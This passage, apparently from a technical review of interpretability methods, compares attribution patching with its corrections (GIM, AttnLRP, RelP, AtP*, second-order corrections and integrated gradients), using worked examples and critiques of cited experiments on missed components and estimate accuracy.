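None of these tests covers every combination of components. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, note that a complete causal account requires patching every subset, which takes $2^n$ forward passes for $n$ components, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$ for the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. They instead train a single ranking so that keeping only the top $k$ components at their clean values preserves the behaviour as well as possible, whatever $k$ is. This objective rewards ranking one of the two redundant keys high but barely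 rewards doing the same for the other, since adding it hardly changes the output.

### Why the gradient nearly vanishes

As derived earlier, the gradient for the score on position $k$ is $\alpha_k (b_k - \sum_j \alpha_j b_j)$, where $b_j$ is the derivative of the metric with respect to the weight on position $j$. Suppose that a group of positions carries the same information, so that $b_j = c$ for each of them. Let $\rho$ be the total weight on all positions outside the group, and $b_{\text{rest}}$ their average derivative. The sum in the bracket is then $(1-\rho)c + \rho\, b_{\text{rest}}$, so for any position $k$ in the group,

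$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial s_k} = \alpha_k\, \rho\, (c - b_{\text{rest}}).$$

When the group holds nearly all the attention, $\rho$ is close to zero and so is the gradient, even if $\alpha_k$ is one half. In the example the gradient is $0.4955 \times 0.0091 \times 1 = 0.0045$.

A saturated head is the special case in which the group has one member. Patching the earlier saturated head moved attention weight to a position with a different effect on the metric, so the true effect was large. When the group has several members, the weight moves to another position with the same value, so the true effect is small. The clean gradient is nearly zero in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

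### The three changes in GIM

GIM leaves the forward pass alone, so the model's predictions stay the same. It uses the formula for attribution patching on edges, but makes three changes to the backward pass:

1. At each softmax, recompute the attention weights with the scores divided by a temperature $T$, and use these flatter weights to calculate the gradient. Edin and colleagues chose $T = 2$ from results on one model and two datasets.
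2. At each normalisation layer, treat the scaling factor as a constant.
3. Wherever the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on its input, halve the gradient. This applies to queries and keys, to attention weights and values, and to the gates in MLPs that have them.

Raising the temperature moves some weight out of the redundant group, which increases $\rho$. With $T = 2$, the scores (4, 4, 0) become (2, 2, 0) and the weights become (0.468, 0.468, 0.063). Dividing the scores by $T$ also puts a factor of $1/T$ in the derivative, so the gradient for the first score is

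$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.468 \times 0.063 \approx 0.015.$$

This is 3.3 times the ordinary gradient. Code that uses the flatter weights but omits the factor of $1/T$ would give 0.030. As the temperature rises, the gradient in this example peaks at about 0.017 near $T = 3$ and then declines. Edin and colleagues likewise found that very high temperatures made their results worse.

Multiplying the new gradient by the change of −8 gives −0.119 for the first key. That is 13 times the effect of changing this key alone, but only a quarter of its share of the joint effect, which is one half. Changing the temperature moves the score towards the joint effect but does not calculate it.

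The same change partly corrects ordinary saturation. In the two-position example whose relative score fell from 6 to −2, it changes the estimate from −0.020 to −0.181, compared with a true effect of −0.878. But the temperature does not depend on the patched score, so the estimate can also be too large. When the relative score rises from 6 to 9, the estimate is 0.068, about 29 times the true effect of 0.0023. The QK fix is exact in both cases.

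Freezing the normalisation addresses another kind of self-repair. If a patch shrinks one part of the residual stream, the whole vector becomes shorter and the normalisation scales it up, which partly restores the part that shrank. Suppose the vector is (3, 4) and the metric is its second coordinate divided by its length. Patching that coordinate from 4 to 2 lowers the metric from 0.80 to 0.55, a change of −0.25. The ordinary gradient predicts −0.14, and the frozen version predicts −0.40, the effect the patch would have without rescaling.

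The halving rule prevents double counting. Suppose a component supplies both factors of a product, so that the metric is $u \times u$, and patching changes $u$ from 1 to 0. The metric falls by 1, but the gradient is 2, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 2. Halving the gradient corrects the estimate. But if the component supplies only one factor and the other stays at 1, the unmodified gradient is already right, and halving it gives half the true effect. Edin and colleagues call the rule an oversimplification because a component may influence a head's queries much more than its keys.

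A key's gradient passes through two products, one between attention weights and values and another between queries and keys. GIM halves the gradient at each product, so the first key's estimate falls to a quarter of its size, from −0.119 to −0.030. This is smaller in magnitude than the −0.036 from plain attribution patching, so a GIM score is useful only for ranking, not for estimating an effect's size.

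Edin and colleagues tested the three changes by removing them one at a time. They scored input tokens, replaced the highest-scoring ones and measured the average fall in the model's output, where a larger fall indicates a better ranking. The temperature change, the part of GIM aimed at attention self-repair, usually contributed least. For Gemma-2 2B answering yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, the full method scored 0.59, compared with 0.53 without the temperature change, 0.37 without frozen normalisation and 0.09 without halving. For Qwen 1.5B on a fact-checking task, removing the temperature change improved the score from 0.51 to 0.62.

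### How often it happens in real models

Edin and colleagues looked for attention self-repair in important sets of attention weights where at least two positions had weights above 0.01. They counted a set as self-repair if the derivatives $b_j$ at those positions were nearly equal, with a standard deviation below a tenth of the mean. They found cases in every input, averaging between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

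They then removed the two largest scores in each case, first separately and then together. In Llama-3.2 1B on the fact-checking task, the joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects. The other models and datasets gave similar results.

This is good evidence that heads often read interchangeable information from several positions, but weaker evidence about how this affects the model's answer. The selection rule picks out cases in which moving weight between the positions should barely matter, so the formula predicts small separate effects. In the original version of the experiment, Edin and colleagues also measured each effect through the clean gradient on the attention weights instead of rerunning the later layers, to exclude compensation elsewhere in the model. Those measurements therefore describe individual heads. The counts also depend on the thresholds,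 which they chose only to get a manageable set of examples.

### Dividing up the output: AttnLRP

GIM takes its halving rule from *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), which extended layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to the operations inside attention. LRP divides the value of the model's output backwards among the inputs to each operation. Its aim differs from GIM's, since the resulting shares, called relevances, describe how much each input contributed to the clean output.

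If $R_{\alpha_j}$ is the relevance of the attention weight on position $j$, their softmax rule gives the score on position $i$ the relevance

$$R_{s_i} = s_i \Big( R_{\alpha_i} - \alpha_i \sum_j R_{\alpha_j} \Big).$$

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the same rule by multiplying each score by its ordinary gradient. AttnLRP therefore doesn't correct vanishing gradients caused by saturation or self-repair.

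With scores of (4, 4, 0), the output is 0.991. AttnLRP gives half of this to the values, 0.248 each for the first two positions, and half to the attention weights. The softmax rule passes only 0.018 from the weights to the scores. The rest of the weights' half, 48% of the whole output, goes to a constant term that belongs to no component. Achtibat and colleagues justify this term by noting that a softmax produces positive weights even when every score is zero. The 0.018 is then split equally between the query and the keys, so the query gets 0.009 and the first two keys get 0.0045 each.

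These shares can change even when the head's computation doesn't. Subtracting 4 from every score gives (0, 0, −4) and leaves the attention weights unchanged. But the first two scores now have zero relevance and the third has all 0.018, because the rule multiplies by the score itself. Attribution patching and the QK fix avoid this because they use changes in scores.

The halving rule has a similar weakness. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the product $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. If a program multiplies the first two numbers first, they get 6 each and the last number gets 12. If it multiplies the last two first, they get 6 each and the first number gets 12. Yet setting any one of the three to zero reduces the product by 24.

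### Holding the attention weights constant: RelP

Another option is to stop the backward pass at the attention weights. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) proposed treating the attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants, because the ordinary gradient doesn't preserve the total relevance at either step. Relevance then passes back through a head only via the values.

*RelP* combines this rule with attribution patching. It multiplies the change in a component's activation by a coefficient from LRP in place of the gradient. Li and Subramani describe the coefficient as a gradient through a replacement model that has the same forward pass but a different backward pass. The replacement model makes four changes:

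- It holds the attention weights constant.
- It holds the normalisation factor constant.
- It writes an activation function such as GeLU as the input times a factor, and holds the factor constant.
- It halves the gradient at gates in MLPs.

The GeLU rule doesn't remove the problem with flat regions. In the earlier example, a neuron's input rose from −3 to 2 and its output rose by 1.96. The factor at −3 is 0.00135, so the rule predicts a rise of 0.007. Unlike the ordinary gradient's estimate, this has the right sign, but it is still far too small.

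RelP is meant to estimate the patch effect. It was tested on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, and for MLP outputs it matches activation patching much better than attribution patching does. For queries and keys, its estimate is exactly zero with every prompt. It also omits any part of an earlier component's effect that passes through a later head's queries or keys. Achtibat and colleagues make the same objection to holding attention constant.

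The following table applies each method to the head with scores (4, 4, 0). In the key column, a noise key lowers the first score to −4. In the query column, a noise query lowers the first two scores to −4.

| Method | Quantity it estimates | First key | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Effect of changing one component | −0.009 | −0.956 |
| QK fix | The same, with later layers linear | −0.009 | −0.956 |
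| Attribution patching | The same, with everything linear | −0.036 | −0.072 |
| GIM | Importance when interacting scores change together | −0.030 | −0.059 |
| RelP | Effect with attention weights held constant | 0 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | Share of the clean output, 0.991 | +0.0045 | +0.009 |

Dropping the query and key route can still improve scores for other parts of a model. You et al. compared AttnLRP with a version of LRP that holds attention constant, using BERT, an older language model, to classify the sentiment of short film reviews. They used the change in output after masking one input token as the ground truth. Scores correlated with this change at 0.52 when attention was held constant and 0.22 with AttnLRP, and most of the improvement came from the middle and later layers. On longer reviews, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.26 with constant attention and 0.25 with AttnLRP.

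The ranking depended on the ground truth. When You and colleagues removed tokens cumulatively instead of one at a time, AttnLRP did slightly better on the short reviews, while constant attention did better on the long ones. Their results also apply only to input tokens, which can receive credit through the values. Queries and keys can't receive credit this way, so holding attention constant doesn't help decide which of them to verify.

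## Finding out which components were missed

A method helps with verification if it ranks the components with the largest patch effects near the top. To find out how often it fails, researchers have to patch every component individually on a model small enough to allow it, then compare the resulting true ranking with the method's ranking.

### Counting the misses

The simplest comparison is a rank plot. Each point is a component, plotted by its estimated rank on the horizontal axis and its true rank on the vertical axis, where rank 1 is the largest effect. If the method is accurate, the points lie near the diagonal. A false negative ranks high by true effect but low by estimate, so it appears towards the bottom right.

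A rank plot shows which components a method misses but not how much compute the misses cost. For that, Kramár and colleagues use the cost of verified recall, the number of forward passes it takes to confirm the $K$ components with the largest true effects. Let $C$ be the cost of computing the estimates, in forward passes, and let $r_i$ be the estimated rank of the component whose true rank is $i$. Verification works down the list of estimates, so it has confirmed all $K$ components only when it reaches the lowest-ranked of them:

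$$\text{cost}(K) = C + \max_{i \le K} r_i.$$

Suppose the five components with the largest effects have estimated ranks of 1, 2, 4, 3 and 60, and computing the estimates takes as much compute as 4 forward passes.

| $K$ | Components to verify | Total cost | Cost with a perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 60 | 64 | 5 |

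The fifth component causes nearly all of the final cost. As $K$ increases further, the cost stays at 64 until the $K$ components include one estimated to rank below 60th. On a graph of cost against $K$, a miss therefore appears as a jump followed by a flat stretch.

Published figures for GPT-2 allow the same calculation on a real model. In the example from Zhang and Wang described earlier, one head ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by estimate. They also report that the estimated top 15 heads include 14 of the true top 15, the estimated top 20 include 19 of the true top 20, and the estimated top 26 include 25 of the true top 26. That head must be the one missing from each list, so confirming the top 7 heads takes 27 patching runs, and so does confirming the top 26. This is nearly four times the 7 runs that a correct ranking would need for the top 7, but only one more than the 26 it would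 need for the top 26.

Kramár and colleagues also reduce the whole curve to a single score, the relative cost. They divide the cost at each $K$ by $K$, the cost of a perfect ordering, and take a weighted geometric mean:

$$\text{relative cost} = \exp\left(\frac{\sum_K \frac{1}{K} \log \frac{\text{cost}(K)}{K}}{\sum_K \frac{1}{K}}\right).$$

Weighting by $1/K$ gives values of $K$ from 10 to 100 about as much influence as values from 100 to 1,000. A perfect ordering that took no compute to find would score 1.

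The score gets worse when the estimates take more compute, as well as when they miss components. Over the top 1,000 components, a perfect ordering scores 1.57 if the estimates take as much compute as 4 forward passes and 4.12 if they take as much as 40. Plain attribution patching and AtP* take roughly these amounts, respectively, in a 36-layer model, assuming a backward pass takes twice the compute of a forward pass. AtP* can therefore score worse than a method that uses less compute but misses more components, and Kramár and colleagues advise readers to look at the full curves.

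### The AtP* experiments

The main evidence about false negatives comes from experiments that Kramár and colleagues published in March 2024. They used four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The metric was the negative log-probability of the correct next token on the clean prompt. They tested neurons separately from attention components (queries, keys, values and head outputs).

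| Prompts | Pairs | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the country of a city (Barcelona and Beijing) | 1 | Neurons |
| Naming the person who receives a drink | 1 | Attention |
| Two unrelated passages from The Pile, a public text dataset | 1 | Both |
| Naming the person who receives a drink, with six possible names | 120 | Attention |
| Choosing between "a" and "an" | 100 | Neurons |

In the single drink prompt, Michael and Jessica go to a bar and Michael gives a drink to someone, so the next word should be "Jessica". In the noise prompt, a third person, Ashley, gives the drink instead. The "a" or "an" set pairs each of ten objects that take "a" with each of ten that take "an".

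Most of the tests used single pairs partly because the true ranking takes so much compute. Pythia-12B has about 5.2 million neuron components to patch on the Barcelona prompt, which is only seven tokens long.

Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with four baselines that use only forward passes:

- The iterative method patches components one at a time in random order. For a set of prompts, it first tries each component on one pair and then concentrates on those with the largest effects.
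- Subsampling patches many random subsets of components, then compares the average effect of the subsets that contain a given component with the average of those that don't.
- The blocks method divides the components into fixed groups and patches each group as a whole. It then checks individual components, starting with the group that had the largest effect.
- The hierarchical method uses groups within groups, splitting each into three. If just one of 5.2 million neurons had any effect, it would find that neuron in about 45 forward passes.

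The last three baselines assume that patching a group has an effect close to the sum of its members' separate effects. The two group-based methods can also miss a component if another member of its group has an opposite effect.

Attribution patching outperformed all four baselines overall. If anything, the comparison favored the baselines, because Kramár and colleagues chose the best-performing settings for subsampling and both group methods, while attribution patching has no settings to tune. Attribution patching did only somewhat worse on the pair of unrelated passages, so its success doesn't depend on prompts that differ in a single controlled detail.

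The QK fix and GradDrop reduced the misses further, but these gains appear mostly in plots, with few numbers. On the Barcelona pair, the QK fix accounted for most of the improvement among attention components. The clearest gains among neurons were the three neurons that GradDrop recovered. The QK fix also helped on the set of 120 pairs, where GradDrop added less.

AtP* still missed some components, but only a small minority. Kramár and colleagues found this by repeating the cost measurement on the Barcelona pair and the single drink pair in Pythia-12B, this time requiring only 90% of the top $K$ components. In the five-component example, no longer requiring the worst-ranked component reduces the cost from 64 to 8.

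This result is only partly reassuring. When $K$ is below 10, finding 90% of the components requires finding all of them, so even the relaxed target allows no misses among the very largest effects. A single miss can also ruin an explanation, as one underestimated edge did in Hanna and colleagues' subject–verb agreement experiment.

### What the experiments left out

Integrated gradients was not among the baselines, so these experiments can't show whether it would have found the components that AtP* missed, or found them with less compute.

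Kramár and colleagues also assessed only the rankings. They did not check the sizes of the estimates or count false positives, because verification corrects both. Anyone who plans to use the estimates without verification needs other evidence. All the models came from one family, and the five groups of prompts cover only a small part of what language models do.

On the two larger prompt sets, the true effect is an average over all the pairs. A component that responds to only one of the six names may have a large effect on a few pairs but a small average. Kramár and colleagues saw a few such components. Comparing methods against the average does not penalize a method for ranking one of them low, although someone studying that name would want to find it.

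All the findings so far come from patching noise activations into the clean prompt. When Kramár and colleagues patched clean activations into the noise prompt instead, the AtP* ranking matched the true ranking notably less well, and they had no satisfactory explanation. They tested this with the 120 drink pairs in Pythia-12B. The choice of metric made little difference when they patched noise activations into the clean prompt.

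This weakness may not be general. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared plain attribution patching with exact patching in Llama-3.1-70B, replacing each head's corrupted activation with its average clean value. The two methods' lists of the top 20, 50 and 150 heads overlapped by 95%, 90% and 91%. This experiment scored whole heads, while the Pythia experiment also scored queries and keys separately, so the different results could come from the type of component, the model or the task.

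Many researchers patch in this direction to find out whether a component is sufficient for a behaviour. Until someone explains the Pythia result, they should measure the misses in this direction separately.

### Later measurements

There seems to be no later measurement of how many components AtP* misses, or of how much compute verified recall takes with integrated gradients (IG). The nearest substitute is a comparison by Zhang and Wang, who left AtP* out of their main results because it scores different kinds of components. They measured what share of the true top heads appeared in an estimated list of the same length. They used 200 prompts from a task that involves choosing a later year, and ran single-component IG with ten steps.

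| Model | Method | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Attribution patching | 70.1% | 51.7% | 49.1% |
| GPT-2 | Single-component IG | 73.0% | 52.4% | 49.4% |
| Pythia-410M | Attribution patching | 76.0% | 63.4% | 49.8% |
| Pythia-410M | Single-component IG | 80.0% | 64.4% | 51.0% |

Integrated gradients found slightly more of the top heads in every column, but still missed about half of the top 20. This is surprising because the method should reproduce the true ranking with enough steps, and it raises the same doubt about the paper's IG calculation as the error measurements did. The table is therefore weak evidence about how many components IG would miss with enough steps to converge.

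Overlap is also a stricter test than verified recall. If a component ranks 10th by true effect, an estimated rank of 11 lowers the top-10 score as much as an estimated rank of 100. In practice, one more forward pass of verification would find the component if its estimated rank were 11.

Attribution patching's results also depend heavily on the model and task. Across nine combinations that Zhang and Wang tested, its average overlap for the top 5 heads ranged from 31.3% for factual questions in Pythia-410M to 87.6% for identifying a recipient in GPT-2, so the miss rate in one experiment doesn't reliably predict the miss rate in another.

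Average error doesn't show which components were missed, because a method can improve many small estimates while missing a few of the components with the largest effects. In Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that a different way of choosing heads to verify reduced the average error by 11%, but the share of the ten largest effects that it found fell from 99.2% to 97.0%.

### A check for large misses

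In a very large model, nobody can afford to compute the true ranking, so the number of misses stays unknown. But Kramár and colleagues found a way to put an upper limit on the largest effect among the components that verification never reached. It uses the same random subsets as their subsampling baseline:

1. Rank the components by estimate, and set aside the top $K$ for verification. Kramár and colleagues set aside 1,024.
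2. Draw a random subset of the rest, including each component independently with probability $p$. They used values of 0.01 or 0.03.
3. Pick a prompt pair at random if there are several. Patch the whole subset at once and record the change in the metric.
4. Repeat this $m$ times. For each component, calculate the average change $\bar{x}_+$ and standard deviation $s_+$ over the $n_+$ runs that included it, and the corresponding $\bar{x}_-$, $s_-$ and $n_-$ for the runs that did not.
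5. Take the difference $D = \bar{x}_+ - \bar{x}_-$ as an estimate of the component's patch effect. Its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_+^2}{n_+} + \frac{s_-^2}{n_-}}.$$

6. Choose a threshold $\theta$ and use Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances, to test whether the component's effect could be as large as $\theta$. The test statistic is $t = (\theta - |D|)/\text{SE}$. The p-value is the probability that a Student's t variable exceeds $t$, with degrees of freedom

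$$\nu = \frac{\text{SE}^4}{\dfrac{s_+^4}{n_+^2(n_+ - 1)} + \dfrac{s_-^4}{n_-^2(n_- - 1)}}.$$

7. Find the largest p-value among the remaining components. The lowest $\theta$ that brings it down to 0.01 is the upper limit at 99% confidence.

The test needs no correction for the number of components, because a component whose true effect is $\theta$ or more is missed only if its own test gives the wrong result, which happens at most 1% of the time.

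Anyone implementing the check should correct two slips in the paper. The standard deviation in Algorithm 1 leaves out a factor of $n$. If $Q$ is the sum of the squared changes over $n$ runs, the correct formula is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{Q - n\bar{x}^2}{n-1}}.$$

Without that factor, the upper limit is higher than necessary. The appendix also describes a search for the largest threshold that passes the test, but every threshold above the limit passes, so the search should be for the smallest.

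With 10,000 runs and $p = 0.03$, for example, about 300 runs include any given component. If the standard deviation is 0.5 in both groups, the standard error is 0.029. Even if none of the 5.2 million neurons in the Barcelona example had any effect, the largest difference among them would be about 0.15 by chance. The test adds another 0.07, so the upper limit would be 0.22. Halving the limit takes four times as many runs.

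The check also assumes that effects are nearly additive, which is a strong assumption when each run patches about 155,000 neurons. If components interact only in pairs, $D$ equals the component's own effect plus $p$ times the sum of its interactions with all the others. A smaller $p$ reduces this bias but requires more runs, because each component appears in fewer of them.

Non-additive effects can make the limit too low. Suppose a behaviour depends on 20 of the remaining components, and patching any one of them destroys it. With $p = 0.03$, a run that includes one of them has a 44% chance of including at least one of the other 19. In those runs the behaviour is already lost, so $D$ averages only 56% of the true effect. The limit could therefore be well below the effect of a component the method missed.

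Welch's test also requires the measured changes to be roughly normally distributed. Kramár and colleagues found that they usually were, and for other cases suggest a bootstrap test, which resamples the measured changes. Over a set of prompt pairs, the check bounds only the average signed effect. A component that raises the metric on half the pairs and lowers it equally on the others has an average effect of zero, however large its effect on each pair.

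Kramár and colleagues tried the check on Pythia models in which they already knew the components' true effects. In one single-pair test, AtP* had left a component with a large effect outside its top 1,024, and the check identified it fairly early. In a test on a prompt set with no large misses, the upper limit kept falling as they added runs. There, the check took far less compute than verification because each run uses one randomly chosen pair, while verifying 1,024 components on every pair takes over 100,000 forward passes.

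If the upper limit is too high, the natural next step is to patch the components with the largest $|D|$ individually. Any real misses are then added to the verified list, and the check can continue without them. The check doesn't depend on how the top $K$ were chosen, so it works equally well after integrated gradients. To compare the two methods' largest misses directly on a model too big for exhaustive patching, one would draw the same subsets for both from the components that neither ranked in its top $K$, then add for each method the components that only it left out.

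## How accurate the corrections are against integrated gradients

Researchers have compared corrected estimates with integrated gradients on how close each estimate comes to the exact effect of patching one component, and on how well a circuit built from the highest-scoring edges performs the task. Results on the two measures can differ. GIM, which changes the gradient rules inside attention, usually estimates the effects of the most important components less accurately than plain attribution patching does, but it produces better circuits than integrated gradients.

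Zhang and Wang published the most detailed comparison of single-component errors in June 2026. They blame most of attribution patching's error on the layers after the patched component, so their correction covers the whole network.

### A second-order correction

Attribution patching keeps only the first term of the Taylor expansion. Zhang and Wang restore the second:

$$\hat{I}^{\,\mathrm{HVP}} = \delta^{\top}\nabla m(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta.$$

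Here $\delta$ is the change in activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. A program never has to build the whole matrix. It needs only the product $H\delta$, called a Hessian-vector product (HVP), which takes two backward passes:

1. Run the model and compute the gradient $\nabla m(a)$, keeping a record of the calculation so that the gradient can itself be differentiated.
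2. Take the dot product of the gradient and $\delta$, which gives a single number.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to $a$. The result is $H\delta$.
4. Take the dot product of $H\delta$ and $\delta$, halve it, and add it to the ordinary estimate.

For small patches, halving the patch cuts the remaining error to about an eighth, whereas the error of attribution patching falls only to a quarter. For large patches the second-order term can overshoot. The multi-step version therefore splits the path into $K$ equal steps and applies the correction at the start of each, at $a_k = a + \frac{k-1}{K}\delta$:

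$$\hat{I}^{\,\mathrm{MS}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ \frac{1}{K}\,\delta^{\top}\nabla m(a_k) + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{\top} H(a_k)\,\delta \right].$$

The multi-step correction is closely related to single-component IG. Both add up changes along the same straight path and converge to the patch effect as the number of steps grows. IG uses only gradients, while the correction also uses curvature, but at half as many points for the same number of backward passes. Five steps of the correction take ten backward passes, as do ten steps of IG.

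Whether IG or second-order steps are more accurate for the same compute depends on where IG takes its gradients. In theory, for a smooth metric, IG with ten midpoints has about a sixteenth of the error of five second-order steps. The earlier two-position example, where a patch lowers the relative score from 6 to −2, fits this prediction. The true effect is −0.878, IG with ten midpoints gives −0.881, and five second-order steps give −0.920. If IG takes its gradients at the clean end of each step instead, it gives −0.833 and is no longer more accurate. Zhang and Wang don't specify which points they used.

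They also turn the second-order term into a reliability score, the size of the correction relative to the ordinary estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{I}|}.$$

A score near 0 means the second-order term hardly matters, and a score of 1 means it is as large as the estimate. The score requires no activation patching. Zhang and Wang suggest estimating every component with attribution patching, then correcting only those whose score exceeds a threshold between 0.1 and 0.3.

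### Saturated heads

We can test both tools on the attention weight of a head with two positions, using pairs of scores from the first section:

| Relative score, clean to noise | Patch effect | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to −2 | −0.878 | −0.0197 | −0.098 | 3.98 |
| −2 to 6 | +0.878 | +0.840 | +3.399 | 3.05 |
| 6 to 9 | +0.0023 | +0.0074 | −0.0036 | 1.49 |
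| 0 to 8 | +0.500 | +2.000 | +2.000 | 0 |

In the first row, where the key is saturated, the corrected estimate is still far too small, but the reliability score flags the problem. In the second row, attribution patching was already within 5% of the truth, but the score still flags it, and the correction predicts a rise of 3.4 in a weight that can't exceed 1. In the last row, the estimate is four times too large, but the score is zero and gives no warning because the curve has no curvature at its steepest point.

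When an attention weight is very close to 0 or 1, its first and second derivatives are almost equal in size. The reliability score is then about half the change in the attention score, whether or not the patch moves any attention. It should therefore flag most saturated keys that matter, along with many that don't. Exact patching can distinguish the keys that matter from the rest, which a single second-order step can't do.

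Zhang and Wang tested the reliability score on 3,600 attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. At a threshold of 0.3, it flagged 40% of all components and 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. Zhang and Wang did not score queries and keys separately, so the hit rate for saturated keys is unknown.

For the saturated key, the QK fix is closer to the true effect than one second-order step, even when the later network is also nonlinear. With the squared attention weight as the metric, the true effect is −0.981, the second-order step gives −0.196 and the QK fix gives −1.752. With the second sigmoid from earlier, the true effect is −0.987, the second-order step gives −0.003 and the QK fix gives −0.027. Both methods badly underestimate the effect on this last metric, but the QK fix would still rank the key higher.

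One could also combine the two corrections by using the QK fix to compute the new attention weights, then taking second derivatives with respect to those weights instead of the key. The estimate would then be exact for the squared weight, and for the second sigmoid it would change from −0.027 to −0.167. Zhang and Wang did not test this combination.

### Reported errors on heads and neurons

On 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang report these errors:

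| Method | Attention-head outputs | Neuron inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 4.4% | 35.2% |
| AtP*, their version | 2.9% | 33.8% |
| GIM | 2.6% | 31.4% |
| One second-order step | 1.0% | 11.7% |

The figures appear to be medians over all components, so they describe a typical head rather than the few that matter most. For heads, the 95% confidence interval is 0.7% to 1.3% for the second-order step and 2.2% to 3.6% for AtP*. The interval for GIM overlaps the one for AtP*.

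Zhang and Wang implemented both AtP* corrections differently from the published method, as described earlier, so the AtP* row doesn't measure that method's accuracy. The published QK fix leaves the estimates for head outputs unchanged. Their version may well have lowered the error from 4.4% to 2.9%, but the exact softmax did not contribute to that improvement. They write that they restricted the AtP* comparison to attention heads, although the same table lists a figure for neurons.

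The neuron results are a better test of whether local fixes are enough. At a neuron's input, the second-order step leaves an error of 11.7%, compared with 4.3% for attribution patching at the neuron's output. In Pythia-2.8B, the errors are 15.6% and 6.2%. Computing the activation function exactly was therefore more accurate than approximating the whole network to second order.

Adding the second-order step at the neuron's output reduces the error only slightly, from 4.3% to 4.0% in the smaller model and from 6.2% to 6.1% in the larger one. If the later layers caused most of the error for neurons, a correction aimed at those layers should have removed much more of it. This indirectly supports the QK fix, which applies the same idea to the softmax.

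Head outputs are different because no step inside the head remains to recompute. All of the error comes from later layers, including their softmaxes, and the second-order step removes most of it. In the earlier GPT-2 example, attribution patching estimates an effect of 0.174 for head L4H11, whose true effect is 0.765, and ranks it 27th instead of 7th. The second-order step raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The reliability score of 1.32 clearly flags the head. Someone verifying heads in order would reach it after 12 patching runs instead of 27, even though the corrected estimate is still only about half the true effect.

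### Integrated gradients at equal cost

For their comparison with single-component IG, Zhang and Wang took the five heads with the largest true effects. They averaged the absolute errors on those heads and divided by the range of the true effects. The five-step correction and ten-step IG each used ten backward passes per head. Zhang and Wang count seven ties and two wins for their method over nine combinations of model and task, including these six:

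| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five second-order steps | Ten-step IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, recipient | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, recipient | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| GPT-2, later year | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Pythia-410M, recipient | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

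The first two rows are the wins, both by less than half a percentage point. The win on Qwen has a p-value of 0.041, which is weak evidence given nine tests. The largest gap, almost ten points on GPT-2's later-year task, counts as a tie because it varied too much between prompts to rule out chance. On the task in the last row, a single step more than doubled the error of attribution patching.

A more serious problem, noted earlier, is that IG's error on the recipient task in Pythia-410M doesn't shrink with more steps. Zhang and Wang state in an appendix that IG recovers the exact effect, but they don't explain this discrepancy. They present 35-step IG's error of 18.5% as evidence that five second-order steps, with an error of 18.0%, are more accurate for less than a third of the compute, but ten-step IG was more accurate than either.

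The errors of the two methods also level off together. On factual questions, both end up near 41% in Gemma-2-2B, 64% in Pythia-410M and 32% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. An abrupt change in the metric could cause errors in both methods, but it probably wouldn't cause almost the same error in both on each model. It is more likely that both had nearly converged to the same value and that the patching experiment measured something else. This would happen if, for example, the experiment patched different token positions from the two methods. Until someone finds the cause, the table is fair evidence that the two methods give similar answers, but it can't reliably show how accurate either one is.

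There is also some doubt about what the second-order correction computes when it covers many heads at once. An appendix describes a single Hessian-vector product for all heads together, from which each head takes its own part. For head $i$ that part is

$$\delta_i^{\top}(H\delta)_i = \delta_i^{\top} H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \delta_i^{\top} H_{ij}\,\delta_j.$$

Only the first term is specific to patching head $i$ alone, while the sum contains its interactions with every other head. In the earlier example with the metric $xy$, attribution patching gives each component its true effect of −1, and correcting each one separately changes nothing. The shared calculation adds 0.5 to each estimate, making it −0.5. Joint IG gives the same score, and it always agrees with the shared calculation when the metric is a quadratic function of components that don't feed into one another.

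Correcting every component reportedly took less than three times as long as attribution patching, which is consistent with the shared calculation. The low errors suggest either that interactions between heads were small in GPT-2 or that Zhang and Wang treated the heads separately. Anyone reusing the code should check this by comparing the shared correction with a separate one on a few components.

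GIM did worse than attribution patching by this top-five measure on 12 of 13 combinations. On GPT-2's recipient task, its error was 54.7%, three times that of attribution patching. GIM looks better on the median errors reported earlier because those reflect typical heads, most of which have small effects. GIM's top five or top ten also included fewer of the true top heads in 17 of 18 comparisons.

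However, Zhang and Wang's ranking results for GIM are not entirely consistent. In a separate table of rank correlations, GIM's four statistics match those of attribution patching to three decimal places, both for Pythia-410M on the recipient task and for Gemma-2-2B on factual questions. Two methods that select different top heads should rarely match this closely.

### Comparisons from the GIM and RelP papers

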